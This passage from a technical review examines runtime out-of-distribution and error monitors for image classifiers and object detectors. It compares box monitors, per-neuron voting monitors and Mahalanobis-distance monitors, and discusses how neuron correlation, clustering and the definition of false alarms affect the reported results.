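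The box monitor outputs yes or no, while the voting monitor outputs a count that is compared with a threshold. Hashemi and colleagues kept the published settings for the boxes and adjusted the voting threshold in every run until the two false alarm rates were similar, then compared detection rates. The voting monitor was comparable or better on most runs, and clearly better on CIFAR-10.

Neither monitor was reliable. On CIFAR-10, the plotted detection rates range from roughly 10% to 90%, depending on the monitor and the number of known classes. Hashemi and colleagues warn that the occasional low detection rates and high false alarm rates are a problem for industrial use.

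They also tried different layers of the MNIST network. Layers 5 to 8 are its fully connected hidden layers, with 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons. The first two columns of results below are theirs, and the last is calculated from those two, assuming "false alarm rate" means the share of alarms that are false.

| Layers monitored | Detection rate | Reported false alarm rate | False alarms per 100 OOD inputs |
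|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.6% | 8.7% | 4.2 |
| 6 | 69.2% | 5.3% | 3.9 |
| 7 | 73.0% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 73.5% | 6.4% | 5.0 |
| 5 and 6 | 70.3% | 8.3% | 6.4 |
| 6 and 7 | 77.0% | 6.5% | 5.4 |
| 7 and 8 | 76.4% | 6.8% | 5.6 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 79.5% | 7.5% | 6.4 |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 80.0% | 9.8% | 8.7 |

Later layers detect more out-of-distribution inputs, which fits the common view that they encode features closer to the class. Monitoring all four layers instead of layer 8 alone raises the detection rate by 6.5 percentage points but also produces about 73% more false alarms. A looser threshold on layer 8 might have achieved a similar gain.

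### What the matched false alarm rate measures

Hashemi and colleagues define the false alarm rate as a share of flagged inputs but also call it the type-1 error, which is normally a share of in-distribution inputs.

The layer results suggest that the reported rate is the share of alarms that are false. Adding layer 6 to layer 5 lowered the rate from 8.7% to 8.3%. If the thresholds stayed the same, a second layer could only add alarms, so the share of in-distribution inputs flagged could not have fallen. The share of alarms that are false can fall, because layer 6 adds many correct alarms.

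Monitors matched on the share of their alarms that are false can still flag different shares of ID inputs, which matters for the comparison with boxes. Suppose a test set has 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs. One monitor catches 400 of the OOD inputs and raises 100 false alarms, while another catches 800 and raises 200. A fifth of each monitor's alarms are false, so the two count as matched, but the first flags 10% of ID inputs and the second flags 20%.

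If two monitors have the same share of false alarms among all their alarms, the one with the higher detection rate also flags proportionally more ID inputs. Some of the voting monitor's lead on CIFAR-10, where the gap was widest, may therefore come from a looser threshold. Plotting the detection rate against the usual false alarm rate, the share of ID inputs flagged, would show how much.

Different definitions of a false alarm further complicate the comparison on CIFAR-10. Henzinger and colleagues report that their networks' accuracy on known classes in the test set ranged from 71% to 95%. They counted an alarm on a misclassified image as correct even if its class was known, whereas Hashemi and colleagues went by class alone and counted such an alarm as false. A monitor that is good at spotting the network's mistakes would therefore look worse under Hashemi and colleagues' rule.

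### Outliers, votes and correlation

Hashemi and colleagues conclude that capturing correlation seems less important than handling outliers through voting. They may be right, but their experiment changed both at once. If better handling of outliers raised the detection rate by 20 points and ignoring correlation lowered it by 10, the voting monitor's detection rate would still be 10 points higher.

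An outlier in the training data stretches a single box much more than it widens the voting monitor's interval. If a neuron's activations on 5,000 training images follow a standard Gaussian, the most extreme values will typically be around −3.7 and 3.7. A single box would extend that far, while the voting monitor's interval runs from −2 to 2. Adding one image with an activation of 10 stretches the box to 10 but moves the upper end of the voting interval only from 2.00 to 2.02.

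The voting monitor can use such narrow intervals because it tolerates some neurons falling outside them. A box rejects an input if one neuron is slightly outside its range, but accepts it if every neuron is just inside its limit. The vote count does the opposite, so regardless of correlation, it is more sensitive to many moderate deviations and less sensitive to a single extreme one.

It is also unclear how much correlation the boxes captured, because that depends entirely on the clustering. Wu and colleagues found that varying the clustering threshold on MNIST made no difference for four of the ten classes.

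A cleaner experiment would build four monitors on the same layer, combining either one or several boxes per class with either a strict test or a count of violations. Lukina and colleagues gave the box monitor a real-valued score in the same year, so it did not have to be limited to a yes-or-no output.

Yahiaoui and colleagues later ran the count-based half of this experiment, varying the number of boxes per class and keeping everything else the same. Their score was the number of violated intervals. They measured AUROC, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

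On CIFAR-10, more boxes improved detection as long as the clustering method kept the clusters compact. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer training images per class, more boxes slightly worsened detection of OOD images similar to the training data. A cluster's highest and lowest values are unreliable when it contains few images. These results suggest that joint information can help a counting monitor when there is enough data to estimate that information.

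Even this test doesn't fully isolate the effect of dependence between neurons. Splitting a class into clusters also limits the damage from outliers, because each outlier widens only one box. For these image networks, the boxes covered the neurons of one late layer and summaries of whole channels, such as the highest value anywhere in the image. In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues themselves combined Gaussian intervals with clustering.

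### How correlation affects the vote count

A monitor that ignores correlation isn't immune to it. Suppose a layer has n neurons, each outside its interval on a share p of ID inputs. Call each such event an exceedance, and let r be the correlation between the exceedances of any two neurons. The number of exceedances then has variance

n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·r]

With 100 neurons and p = 5%, the average count is 5 whatever the correlation. If the neurons are independent, the standard deviation is 2.2. If r = 0.1, the bracket equals 10.9 and the standard deviation rises to 7.2. A small correlation has such a large effect because each of the 4,950 pairs of neurons adds to the variance.

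We need the whole distribution of the count to compute alarm rates. The table uses the binomial distribution for independent neurons. For correlated neurons, it uses the beta-binomial, a standard model for correlated yes-or-no events. We assume that each neuron leaves its interval on 15% of OOD inputs, compared with 5% of in-distribution inputs, and that the correlation is the same for both.

| | Independent | r = 0.1 |
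|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the count on ID inputs | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| False alarm rate with an alarm at 10 or more exceedances | 2.8% | 18% |
| Lowest alarm level that keeps false alarms below 5% | 10 | 21 |
| Detection rate at that level | 94% | 27% |

A developer who assumed independence would set the alarm at 10 exceedances and get about six times as many false alarms as expected. Calibrating on held-out data avoids this mistake without modeling the correlation, because the observed counts already include its effect. But calibration raises the alarm level from 10 to 21, and the monitor then misses most of the OOD inputs it would catch if the neurons were independent.

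The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and it assumes fairly strong correlation between activations. Gaussian activations would need a correlation of about 0.42, positive or negative, between every pair of neurons to reach it. If the activations correlate at 0.2, the exceedances correlate at only about 0.02 and the standard deviation of the count is 3.9.

Correlation also limits how much a larger layer can help. At r = 0.1, the share of exceedances among 40 neurons is as noisy as it would be among 8 independent ones, and the share among 320 neurons is as noisy as it would be among about 10. Layer 5 of the MNIST network had eight times as many neurons as layer 8 but detected far less, probably mainly because its features are less class-specific.

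A plain count is the same whether 15 exceedances usually occur together or have never coincided before. A multivariate monitor could give less weight to the familiar combination and flag the new one.

### Joint Gaussians as the next step

Hashemi and colleagues proposed using correlations between neurons by fitting a joint Gaussian and replacing the two-standard-deviation rule with a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance. The Gaussian could cover an entire layer or a subset of its neurons. With several subsets, each would contribute one vote. Smaller subsets need less computation, and their covariance matrices are easier to estimate.

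A covariance matrix for a layer of 320 neurons has 51,360 distinct entries per class, while 32 separate matrices for groups of ten have 1,760 in total. However, the grouped monitor ignores correlations between neurons in different groups. Hashemi and colleagues also suggested mixtures of several Gaussians, which can approximate distributions that a single Gaussian fits badly.

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, presents a tool that runs 19 monitors under common conditions. Its results for the voting monitor and a Mahalanobis monitor are hard to interpret. On a fully connected MNIST network, the reported AUROC was 16% for the voting monitor and 97% for the Mahalanobis monitor when the OOD inputs were handwritten Japanese characters. On digits with inverted colours, the figures were 0% and 100%.

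An AUROC of 0% means that the monitor separated the two groups perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order, so the sign of the score was probably reversed. Reversing the sign would give the voting monitor 84% on the Japanese characters and 100% on the inverted digits. The Mahalanobis monitor would still score higher on the characters and on noisy and rotated digits, but not on digits with increased contrast. Azeem and colleagues left out the box monitor because it has no single threshold from which to compute an AUROC.

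### Extending the votes to object detection

An image classifier gives the whole image one label, but an object detector labels many objects in the same image, so its monitor can't look up the intervals for a single predicted class. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) instead uses one interval per neuron for all images, regardless of class. A pedestrian affects only a few neurons, and which ones depends on where the pedestrian is, so most of the values in a "pedestrian" interval would have nothing to do with pedestrians.

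The method was tested on PolyYolo, a detector trained on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. The intervals were computed from 500 training images, and the neurons outside their intervals were then counted on each of 100 further images. The p-value of a new image is the share of these 100 images with at least as many neurons outside their intervals, and the monitor used a threshold of 5%. This calibration automatically accounts for correlation between neurons because it compares each count with observed counts.

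They monitored two of the network's last layers separately. One normalises activations, and the other applies leaky ReLU, a version of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. Each figure below is the number of images flagged out of 100.

| Test images | Leaky ReLU layer | Normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Cityscapes | 3 | 6 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 7 | 9 |
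| Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 91 | 92 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| Random black and white pixels, both strengths | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial attack, strength 0.02 | 65 | 61 |
| Adversarial attack, strength 0.04 | 92 | 89 |
| Adversarial attack, strength 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| KITTI (another street dataset) | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2 (Audi's street dataset) | 100 | 100 |

The perfect scores on KITTI and A2D2 may overstate the monitor's usefulness. KITTI also consists of pictures taken from a car in a German city, so the monitor may have reacted more to the camera or the image processing than to anything dangerous. Hashemi and colleagues don't report PolyYolo's accuracy on either dataset. If PolyYolo still found the cars and pedestrians there, the alarms would be correct for OOD detection but false for OMS detection.

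With the weakest noise, PolyYolo still found large objects but missed many others, yet the monitor flagged fewer than one image in ten. The experiment didn't include a multivariate monitor, so we can't tell whether modelling correlation would have caught more. *BAM* (2024) later applied box monitors to the same task.

Missed objects in ordinary driving are much harder to catch than a change of dataset. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a detector that works on laser scans instead of camera images. The detector missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead of the car in about 15% of the test scans. Comparing each scan's activation statistics with those of the most similar error-free training scans gave an AUROC of 61.7%. A monitor trained on labelled examples of missed objects reached 68.6% from single scans and 70.4% from sequences of four. The four-scan monitor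 had to flag 76% of the scans without a missed object to catch 95% of the scans with one.

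## One network monitored with and without correlation

In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues tested a joint Gaussian, which they had proposed as the next step three years earlier. They put several Gaussian monitors on the same 64-neuron layer of the same CIFAR-10 network, so the differences between the monitors can't be due to the network or the choice of layer.

Three of these monitors matter most here. The first is the per-neuron voting monitor, which uses only each neuron's mean and standard deviation. The second adds the clustering used in the box monitors. It splits the recorded activation vectors into three clusters and computes a separate mean and standard deviation for every neuron in each cluster. The third fits a multivariate Gaussian to the whole layer, with all the covariances and no clusters. Hashemi and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flags 10% of correctly classified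 images.

They then measured detection on 11 sets of OMS inputs. The sets include misclassified CIFAR-10 images, images with altered brightness or salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), and images from other datasets, such as CIFAR-100, GTSRB and DTD (a collection of textures). Their 2021 comparison had tested for unknown classes, so this one comes closer to the error detection that Guérin and colleagues recommend.

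### Detection at 10% false alarms

The table gives the average detection rate over the test sets for each dataset.

| Monitor | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Per-neuron, no clusters | about 6% | 46.1% |
| Per-neuron, with clusters | about 23% | 66.0% |
| Multivariate, no clusters | about 26% | no result |

On CIFAR-10, adding the covariances raised the average detection rate by about 20 percentage points. Adding clusters to the per-neuron monitor raised it by 17 points.

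The multivariate monitor's lead over the clustered one is fragile, since it did better on 6 of the 11 sets and worse on the other 5. It trailed most on salt-and-pepper noise, where it caught 15.6% of the images and the clustered monitor caught 26.2%. Without that set, its average lead would grow from about three percentage points to about four.

All three monitors miss most of the network's errors. The best of them, the multivariate monitor, detected only 24.2% of misclassified CIFAR-10 images. Suppose the network gets 200 of 1,000 ordinary images wrong. The monitor would flag 48 of those errors and miss 152, and it would also flag 80 of the 800 correct predictions. About 38% of its alarms would be for real errors, compared with 20% if it flagged images at random.

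### Worse than random alarms

A monitor that raised alarms at random on 10% of inputs would catch 10% of the errors. On most of the CIFAR-10 sets, the unclustered per-neuron monitor caught fewer than that. By its measure, the inputs it should have flagged were more normal than the correctly classified images.

A small difference in how often neurons leave their intervals can produce this result. Suppose 64 independent neurons each leave their interval on 5% of acceptable inputs. An alarm that requires at least six neurons to be outside their intervals then flags 10% of these inputs. If each neuron leaves its interval on only 4.4% of the unfamiliar inputs, the same rule flags about 6% of them.

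One possible explanation is that unfamiliar images activate the network's learned features less strongly, which leaves most neurons close to the middle of their usual range. This is a conjecture, but the two-neuron example shows how it could also explain why the multivariate monitor succeeds. The ID distribution is the same as before, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the OOD inputs have the same mean but variances of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.65, each neuron varies less than usual, but the two activations rise and fall together less consistently.

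At a 10% false alarm rate, the sum of squared z-scores detects about 6% of these OOD inputs and the Mahalanobis distance detects about 27%. The same inputs can therefore score as ordinary when neurons are monitored one by one and as unusual when they are monitored together. The numbers were chosen to resemble the averages in the study, so they only show that the explanation is possible. Checking it would require the variances and correlations of the real activations.

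### What the 20-point gain measures

The gain from 6% to 26% isn't due only to correlation, because the two monitors also combine the neurons differently. The voting monitor checks only whether each neuron's activation is outside its interval, while a Gaussian density depends on the size of every deviation.

The missing comparison is between the full Mahalanobis distance and the same score with every covariance set to zero. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) describes two such models for OOD detection, one in which each cluster has a full covariance matrix and one in which it has only a variance for each dimension.

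The clustered per-neuron monitor recovers most of the gain, even though it still treats the neurons in each cluster separately. The clusters may capture much of the useful dependence between neurons, or they may help for another reason, such as narrower intervals that limit the damage from outliers.

### Clusters helped one monitor and hurt the other

Clustering nearly quadrupled the per-neuron monitor's average detection rate on CIFAR-10 but made the multivariate monitor worse. The results on misclassified CIFAR-10 images were as follows.

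| Clusters in the multivariate monitor | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Two | 20.1% |
| Three | 16.2% |

This may be partly because clusters and covariances capture some of the same information. In the two-neuron example, k-means with three clusters cuts the ellipse into three pieces along its length. The correlation falls from 0.9 in the whole cloud to about 0.65 in the two outer pieces and 0.39 in the middle one. A per-neuron monitor therefore loses less by ignoring correlation within each piece than by ignoring it across the whole cloud. A multivariate monitor already accounts for the correlation, so clustering gives it little new information.

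That would explain why clusters don't help the multivariate monitor, but not why they hurt it. Overfitting may be the reason. A covariance matrix for 64 neurons has 2,080 distinct entries, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If each class is split into three clusters, the average cluster has fewer than 1,700 images for estimating those entries. The Bayesian paper reports that full covariance matrices can still overfit high-dimensional embeddings (vectors of activations) even with a hierarchical prior, which shares information between clusters. This was one reason for its diagonal version.

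The shape of the clusters may also explain the loss. If a class forms one roughly Gaussian cloud, splitting it produces pieces with abrupt edges, and a Gaussian fitted to such a piece extends past the cut. Both explanations are conjectures. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of training images could test the first by showing whether the loss shrinks with more data.

The number of clusters matters more than which of the two best monitors is used. The multivariate monitor lost 8 points on misclassified images when it went from no clusters to three, while it led the clustered per-neuron monitor by only about 3 points on average. Hashemi and colleagues tuned the number of clusters beforehand, so the clustered monitor's result also depends on how well that tuning carries over to a new network.

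### The claimed gain of ten points

Hashemi and colleagues claim that their clustered per-neuron monitor improves detection on CIFAR-10 by at least 10 percentage points. It does so on all 11 sets when compared with the unclustered monitor on the same layer. But its gain over a monitor from earlier work, also in their table, is smaller than that on one set, images with altered brightness. The clustered monitor caught 24.6% of these and the earlier one 15.8%, a gain of 8.8 points.

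The choice of baseline matters more on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, clustering raised the average by 20 points over the unclustered monitor on the same layer, slightly more than on CIFAR-10. But the earlier monitor averaged 59.5% on GTSRB, so the gain over it was only 6.5 points, compared with at least 9.9 points on CIFAR-10.

Unfortunately, the study has no multivariate result for GTSRB. The per-neuron monitors work much better on traffic signs, where they already catch two thirds of the errors, so the benefit of modelling covariances may be different there. GTSRB also has fewer images per class than CIFAR-10, which would make a covariance matrix harder to estimate.

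### Monitoring a quarter of the neurons

Hashemi and colleagues also tried monitoring fewer neurons. They ranked them by gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if a neuron's activation changed slightly, and kept only the most influential ones. The average detection rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Share of neurons monitored | Number of neurons | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
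| 100% | 64 | 23.4% |
| 75% | 48 | 18.7% |
| 50% | 32 | 21.3% |
| 25% | 16 | 21.1% |

The monitor kept 90% of its detection rate when it used 16 of its 64 neurons. Strong correlation between the neurons could explain this, since the other 48 would then mostly repeat the information in the first 16. It could also be that the less influential neurons carry little information about errors.

Oddly, though, removing 16 neurons hurt detection more than removing 48. If the ranking were reliable and the measurements precise, detection should change more smoothly, so differences of two or three points in this study are probably not strong evidence.

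Part of the unevenness could come from counting votes. A count over 16 neurons has only 17 possible values, so the false alarm rate jumps as the alarm threshold moves from one value to the next. If the neurons are independent and each falls outside its interval on 5% of acceptable inputs, an alarm at two or more votes flags 19% of those inputs, and an alarm at three or more flags 4%. No threshold gives 10% unless the developer also adjusts the width of the intervals.

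### How far the numbers can be trusted

Some of the test sets seem to be small. The detection rates on GTSRB, DTD and CIFAR-100 are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 images in each. Azeem and colleagues, whose tool Monitizer ran the experiments, give the usual formula for the uncertainty of such a rate:

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a detection rate of 26% on 100 images, the formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 35%. The difference between two monitors may be less uncertain than this interval suggests, because they were tested on the same images, but a small difference on one of these sets is still weak evidence that one monitor is better. The gap between 6% and 26%, averaged over 11 sets, is much harder to attribute to chance.

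Hashemi and colleagues also used one small network per dataset, a limitation that a larger test set would not remove. Retraining the same network from a different random start would give different neurons with different correlations. Without such repeats, we can't tell how much of the result is due to the method and how much to this particular network.

### Two other candidates for a direct comparison

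The MNIST comparison by Azeem and colleagues seemed to favour the Mahalanobis monitor over the voting monitor when run on a graphics processor (GPU). When they repeated the run on an ordinary processor (CPU), the Mahalanobis monitor's AUROC fell from 100% to 12% on digits with inverted colours and from 97% to 50% on Japanese characters. The voting monitor's figures did not change.

They trace the problem to a standard software routine that estimates the covariance matrix. Activations computed on the two kinds of hardware differ by up to one part in a million, and this can change the routine's output enormously. A plausible explanation is that some directions have almost no variance and so get enormous weight in the Mahalanobis distance, so a tiny rounding error can change the score a lot. A per-neuron monitor that counts votes is much less sensitive to such errors, because a neuron with a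 wildly wrong value still gets only one vote.

Once its apparently reversed sign is corrected, the voting monitor scores 84% on the Japanese characters, which is lower than the Mahalanobis monitor's score on one processor and much higher than its score on the other. In a separate run, the voting monitor caught every inverted digit once its threshold had been tuned, which supports the correction. The comparison is more informative about numerical stability than about the value of correlation. The 2024 study used the same tool, so it would be sensible to repeat its multivariate test on different hardware.

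The second candidate, *SafetyCage* (Johnsen and Remonato, 2024), detects misclassified inputs. It fits a multivariate Gaussian for each class to the pre-activations of correctly classified training images, and flags predictions with a large Mahalanobis distance. Johnsen and Remonato planned to compare this with a univariate version, but the paper reports only the multivariate one. It does include a narrower test of correlation between layers, rather than between neurons.

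The MNIST network had hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons and an output layer of 10. It misclassified 196 of 10,000 test images. The simplest detector used only the last hidden layer. Others used all three layers, either by joining them into one vector of 394 values with a single covariance matrix, or by computing a distance for each layer and combining the three results. Computing the distances separately ignores 36,608 covariances between neurons in different layers.

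| What the detector used | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 58% | 5% |
| All layers in one joint Gaussian | 44% | 5% |
| All layers separately, Cauchy combination | 63% | 6% |
| All layers separately, Fisher combination | 73% | 8% |

The Fisher and Cauchy methods each merge several p-values into one. Johnsen and Remonato chose each threshold to balance missed errors against false alarms, so the false alarm rates differ slightly. Even so, the joint Gaussian clearly did worst. It used every neuron that the last-layer detector used, plus 266 more, but caught fewer errors at about the same false alarm rate.

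But ignoring the covariances between layers also changes how much each layer counts. The output layer contributes only 10 of the 394 dimensions in the joint Gaussian, but one of the three p-values in the separate version. A follow-up paper, *SPARDACUS SafetyCage* (Johnsen, Remonato and colleagues, 2025), found that the output layer was the most useful for detecting misclassifications and that adding earlier layers did not necessarily help. The separate version may have performed better mainly because it gives the output layer more weight.

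The Gaussian assumption also failed badly on this network. If the 128 pre-activations in the last hidden layer followed a multivariate Gaussian, 5% of correctly classified images would have a squared Mahalanobis distance above about 155. That threshold flagged 23% of them. The best threshold set with the Gaussian formula was a squared distance of about 264, which corresponds to a nominal false alarm rate of about 2 in 100 billion. It caught 117 of the 196 errors (60%) and flagged 526 correct predictions (5.4%). Setting the threshold from the observed distances instead of the formula gave nearly the same result without such an extreme setting, so the failure affects calibration more than the ranking of inputs.

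The much simpler on-off monitor reached similar rates on MNIST. The monitors were tested on different networks, so we can't tell from these rates which is better, but the full covariance matrix gave no obvious advantage.

Johnsen and Remonato used the same simple architecture on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was only 49% and their detector performed about as well as random guessing. In a two-dimensional visualisation of the last hidden layer, correctly and wrongly classified images overlapped completely, whereas on MNIST the errors tended to lie near the edges of the classes. A monitor that measures distance from the centre of a class works only if errors lie further out than correct predictions. When they don't, a better description of the correct predictions won't help much, whether or not it includes correlation.

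The follow-up therefore also records the activations of misclassified images. For each class and layer, it looks for the weighted combination of neurons that differs most between correct and wrong predictions, then tests new inputs on that combination alone. The score is still multivariate, but it uses examples of errors to choose the combination instead of treating every rare combination as suspicious. *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors* (Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, 2025) reports a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.48 for this detector in a later MNIST example, where 1 means perfect flags and 0 means random ones. The best Mahalanobis version had reached 0.31, but the two experiments used different networks and test sets, so the gain may not come entirely from the change of method.

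## Mahalanobis distance and the directions in which activations barely vary

The Mahalanobis distance became a standard score for OOD detection after Lee and colleagues used it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) to beat the leading methods of the time. They derived their detector from how a network tells classes apart, but two years later Kamoi and Kobayashi found that it gets most of its information from directions in activation space along which the training images barely differ. A monitor that checks neurons one by one can easily miss an input that deviates along such a direction.

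### The 2018 detector

In its basic form, the detector monitors the last hidden layer. It stores the mean activation vector μ_c of each class c. To get the covariance matrix, it subtracts each training image's class mean from its activations and pools the results from all classes. Every class therefore shares the same matrix Σ. If f(x) is the activation vector of a new input x, its anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

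M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Estimating one covariance matrix shared by all classes takes much less data than estimating a separate one for each class. For a layer of 512 neurons, each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images for estimating a shared matrix, but only 5,000 per class for estimating separate ones.

Lee and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for sharing one covariance matrix across classes. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution and all the covariances are equal, the quadratic term f(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹f(x) cancels when we use Bayes' rule to compare two classes. The remaining terms are linear in f(x), as they are in a softmax output layer, which turns activations into class probabilities. They concluded that the activations of a trained classifier might follow such Gaussians. As a check, they assigned each test image to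 the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, and this was about as accurate as the network's own output.

They added two refinements. The first, input pre-processing, shifts every pixel of a new image by a small fixed amount in whichever direction reduces the distance, then computes the score again. In their experiments, this separated ID from OOD images more clearly. The second, a layer ensemble, computes a distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum. A logistic regression on 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images sets the weights.

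The table shows their results for a 34-layer ResNet (a common type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD images came from SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. ODIN, the leading method at the time, uses the softmax output and its own input pre-processing.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.88% | 32.47% |
| ODIN | 96.65% | 86.55% |
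| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer only | 93.92% | 54.51% |
| With input pre-processing | 98.30% | 92.26% |
| With layer ensemble | 98.37% | 91.45% |
| With both | 99.14% | 96.42% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The distance by itself did worse than ODIN, so the 99.14% result depends heavily on the refinements. It also depends on tuning the detector on examples of the OOD data. When Lee and colleagues tuned it on adversarial images instead, the AUROC on SVHN fell from 98.4% to 84.4% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The 93.92% is the most useful figure for the question of correlation because it involves no refinements.

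### Splitting the distance by component

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted that all classes have the same covariance. A softmax layer compares inputs mainly by the direction of their activation vectors, so each class tends to stretch out from the origin in its own direction. They trained an MNIST classifier with only two neurons in its last hidden layer, and a plot showed that the shared covariance fitted the classes badly. The detector still works well on large layers, so they suspected that it relies on directions that hardly matter for classification.

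To test this, they used the squared distance as a sum over principal components, in which component i adds yᵢ²/λᵢ, the input's squared coordinate divided by the variance. They numbered the components from the largest variance to the smallest. The partial Mahalanobis distance keeps only the terms in a chosen set S:

d²(S) = sum of yᵢ²/λᵢ over all i in S

They also defined a marginal Mahalanobis distance, which ignores the class labels. It is the distance from the mean of a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set.

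They then repeated the SVHN experiment without the refinements. The first nine of the 512 components, a number they chose arbitrarily, account for about 70% of the variance.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance to nearest class, all components | 93.92% |
| Distance to nearest class, components 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Distance to nearest class, components 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
| Marginal distance, all components | 93.92% |
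| Marginal distance, components 10 to 512 | 93.94% |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 89.33% |

Discarding the nine components with the most variance does not make detection worse, but keeping only those nine gives a worse result than the plain Euclidean distance. The class labels also make no difference to detection, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the detector measures confidence in a class.

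A separate test measured how much the same components contribute to classification. Logistic regression classified 94.1% of images correctly, whether it used all 512 components or only the first nine. With components 10 to 512, its accuracy fell to 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. Kamoi and Kobayashi did not subtract the class means in this test, so these are the components of the marginal distance. The corresponding detection figure is 93.94%. It makes sense that nine components are enough to separate ten classes, because the means of ten classes always fit in nine dimensions.

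So the components that are nearly useless for classifying detect house numbers better than the ones useful for classifying. This is because the SVHN images vary more than the training images, even on components where the training images have very little variance. Dividing by a small λᵢ turns this excess into a large score.

If the distance and ODIN use different information, combining them should help, and it often does. Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned detectors on SVHN and tested them on LSUN, a set of scene images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reached an AUROC of 81.1%, the marginal distance 88.1%, and the combination 96.9%. With CIFAR-100, however, the combination reached only 56.4%, while the marginal distance alone reached 76.7%. This drop may have more to do with tuning the weights on one kind of OOD image than with the information in each score.

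*MaRS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for microscope images of tissue. More than 90% of the variance in the vectors it scores lies in fewer than a third of the principal components, and the OOD images stand out mostly in the remaining components. But Janiak and colleagues found that low-variance directions contribute most to detection in some networks and not in others.

### Why single neurons can look normal

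A component with a tiny variance is usually a mixture of many neurons. Each neuron may vary a lot while the mixture stays almost constant, as the difference between the activations does in the two-neuron example.

Suppose an input departs from the training data by k standard deviations along a component with variance λ. If uⱼ is the weight of neuron j in that component, the neuron's activation changes by k·√λ·uⱼ. With hundreds of neurons, both √λ and uⱼ can be very small.

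If a layer has 512 neurons, each with variance 1, and a component with variance 0.001 weights them all equally apart from sign, each weight has a size of 1/√512, or about 0.044. The component's standard deviation is about 0.032, so an input that departs by ten standard deviations along it shifts each neuron by only 10 × 0.032 × 0.044 = 0.014 of the neuron's own standard deviation. That shift will push hardly any neuron out of its interval, so a box monitor or a voting monitor will almost certainly miss the departure.

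Adding up the squared z-scores doesn't help. Averaged over ordinary inputs, the departure raises this sum by 0.1 and the squared Mahalanobis distance by 100. For Gaussian activations, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32 on ID inputs, so an increase of 100 is about three standard deviations. The sum of squared z-scores has the same mean and at least as large a standard deviation, so an increase of 0.1 is too small to detect.

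However, a low-variance direction can also be a single neuron. If a ReLU neuron outputs almost exactly zero on every training image, its variance is tiny, and a per-neuron monitor that divides by this variance will detect when the neuron becomes active. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results don't show how much of the signal comes from such neurons and how much from combinations of neurons.

Comparing the Mahalanobis distance with the Euclidean distance can't show whether correlations help, because the Euclidean distance, unlike the per-neuron baseline, also ignores differences in variance between neurons. Some of the gain from 89.33% to 93.92% might therefore come from giving each neuron its own scale. Later work often has the same problem. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026) replaced the Euclidean distance with a Mahalanobis distance in a detector for factory defects, and the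 mean AUROC on three industrial datasets rose from 0.981 to 0.986. But it also changed how the detector selects the training examples it stores, which could explain some of this small gain.

### Full covariance against its own diagonal

A proper test compares the Euclidean distance, a distance that uses only the variances, and the full Mahalanobis distance on the same activations. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) ran this test in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, using MVTec AD, a dataset of photographs of manufactured objects and materials in 15 categories. The detector learns from flawless examples of one category and must recognise damaged ones.

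Their network, EfficientNet-B4, had been trained to classify everyday photographs and was not trained further. They took its features at nine depths, or levels. Each feature is the activation of one channel averaged over the image. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the AUROCs.

| Level | Euclidean | Variances only | Full covariance | Gain from variances | Gain from covariances |
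|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5% | 51.6% | 60.3% | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 58.1% | 59.2% | 71.1% | 1.1 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 62.6% | 66.1% | 82.1% | 3.5 | 16.0 |
| 7 | 82.9% | 85.1% | 96.7% | 2.2 | 11.6 |
| 9 | 83.3% | 87.8% | 93.1% | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| All nine, summed | 75.3% | 79.5% | 94.8% | 4.2 | 15.3 |

The covariances added more than the variances at all nine levels. At level 7, where the full distance did best, scaling each feature accounted for only 2.2 of the 13.8 points between the Euclidean and the full distance. At level 9 it accounted for nearly half the difference, so the ratio from any one level may not hold in the SVHN experiment.

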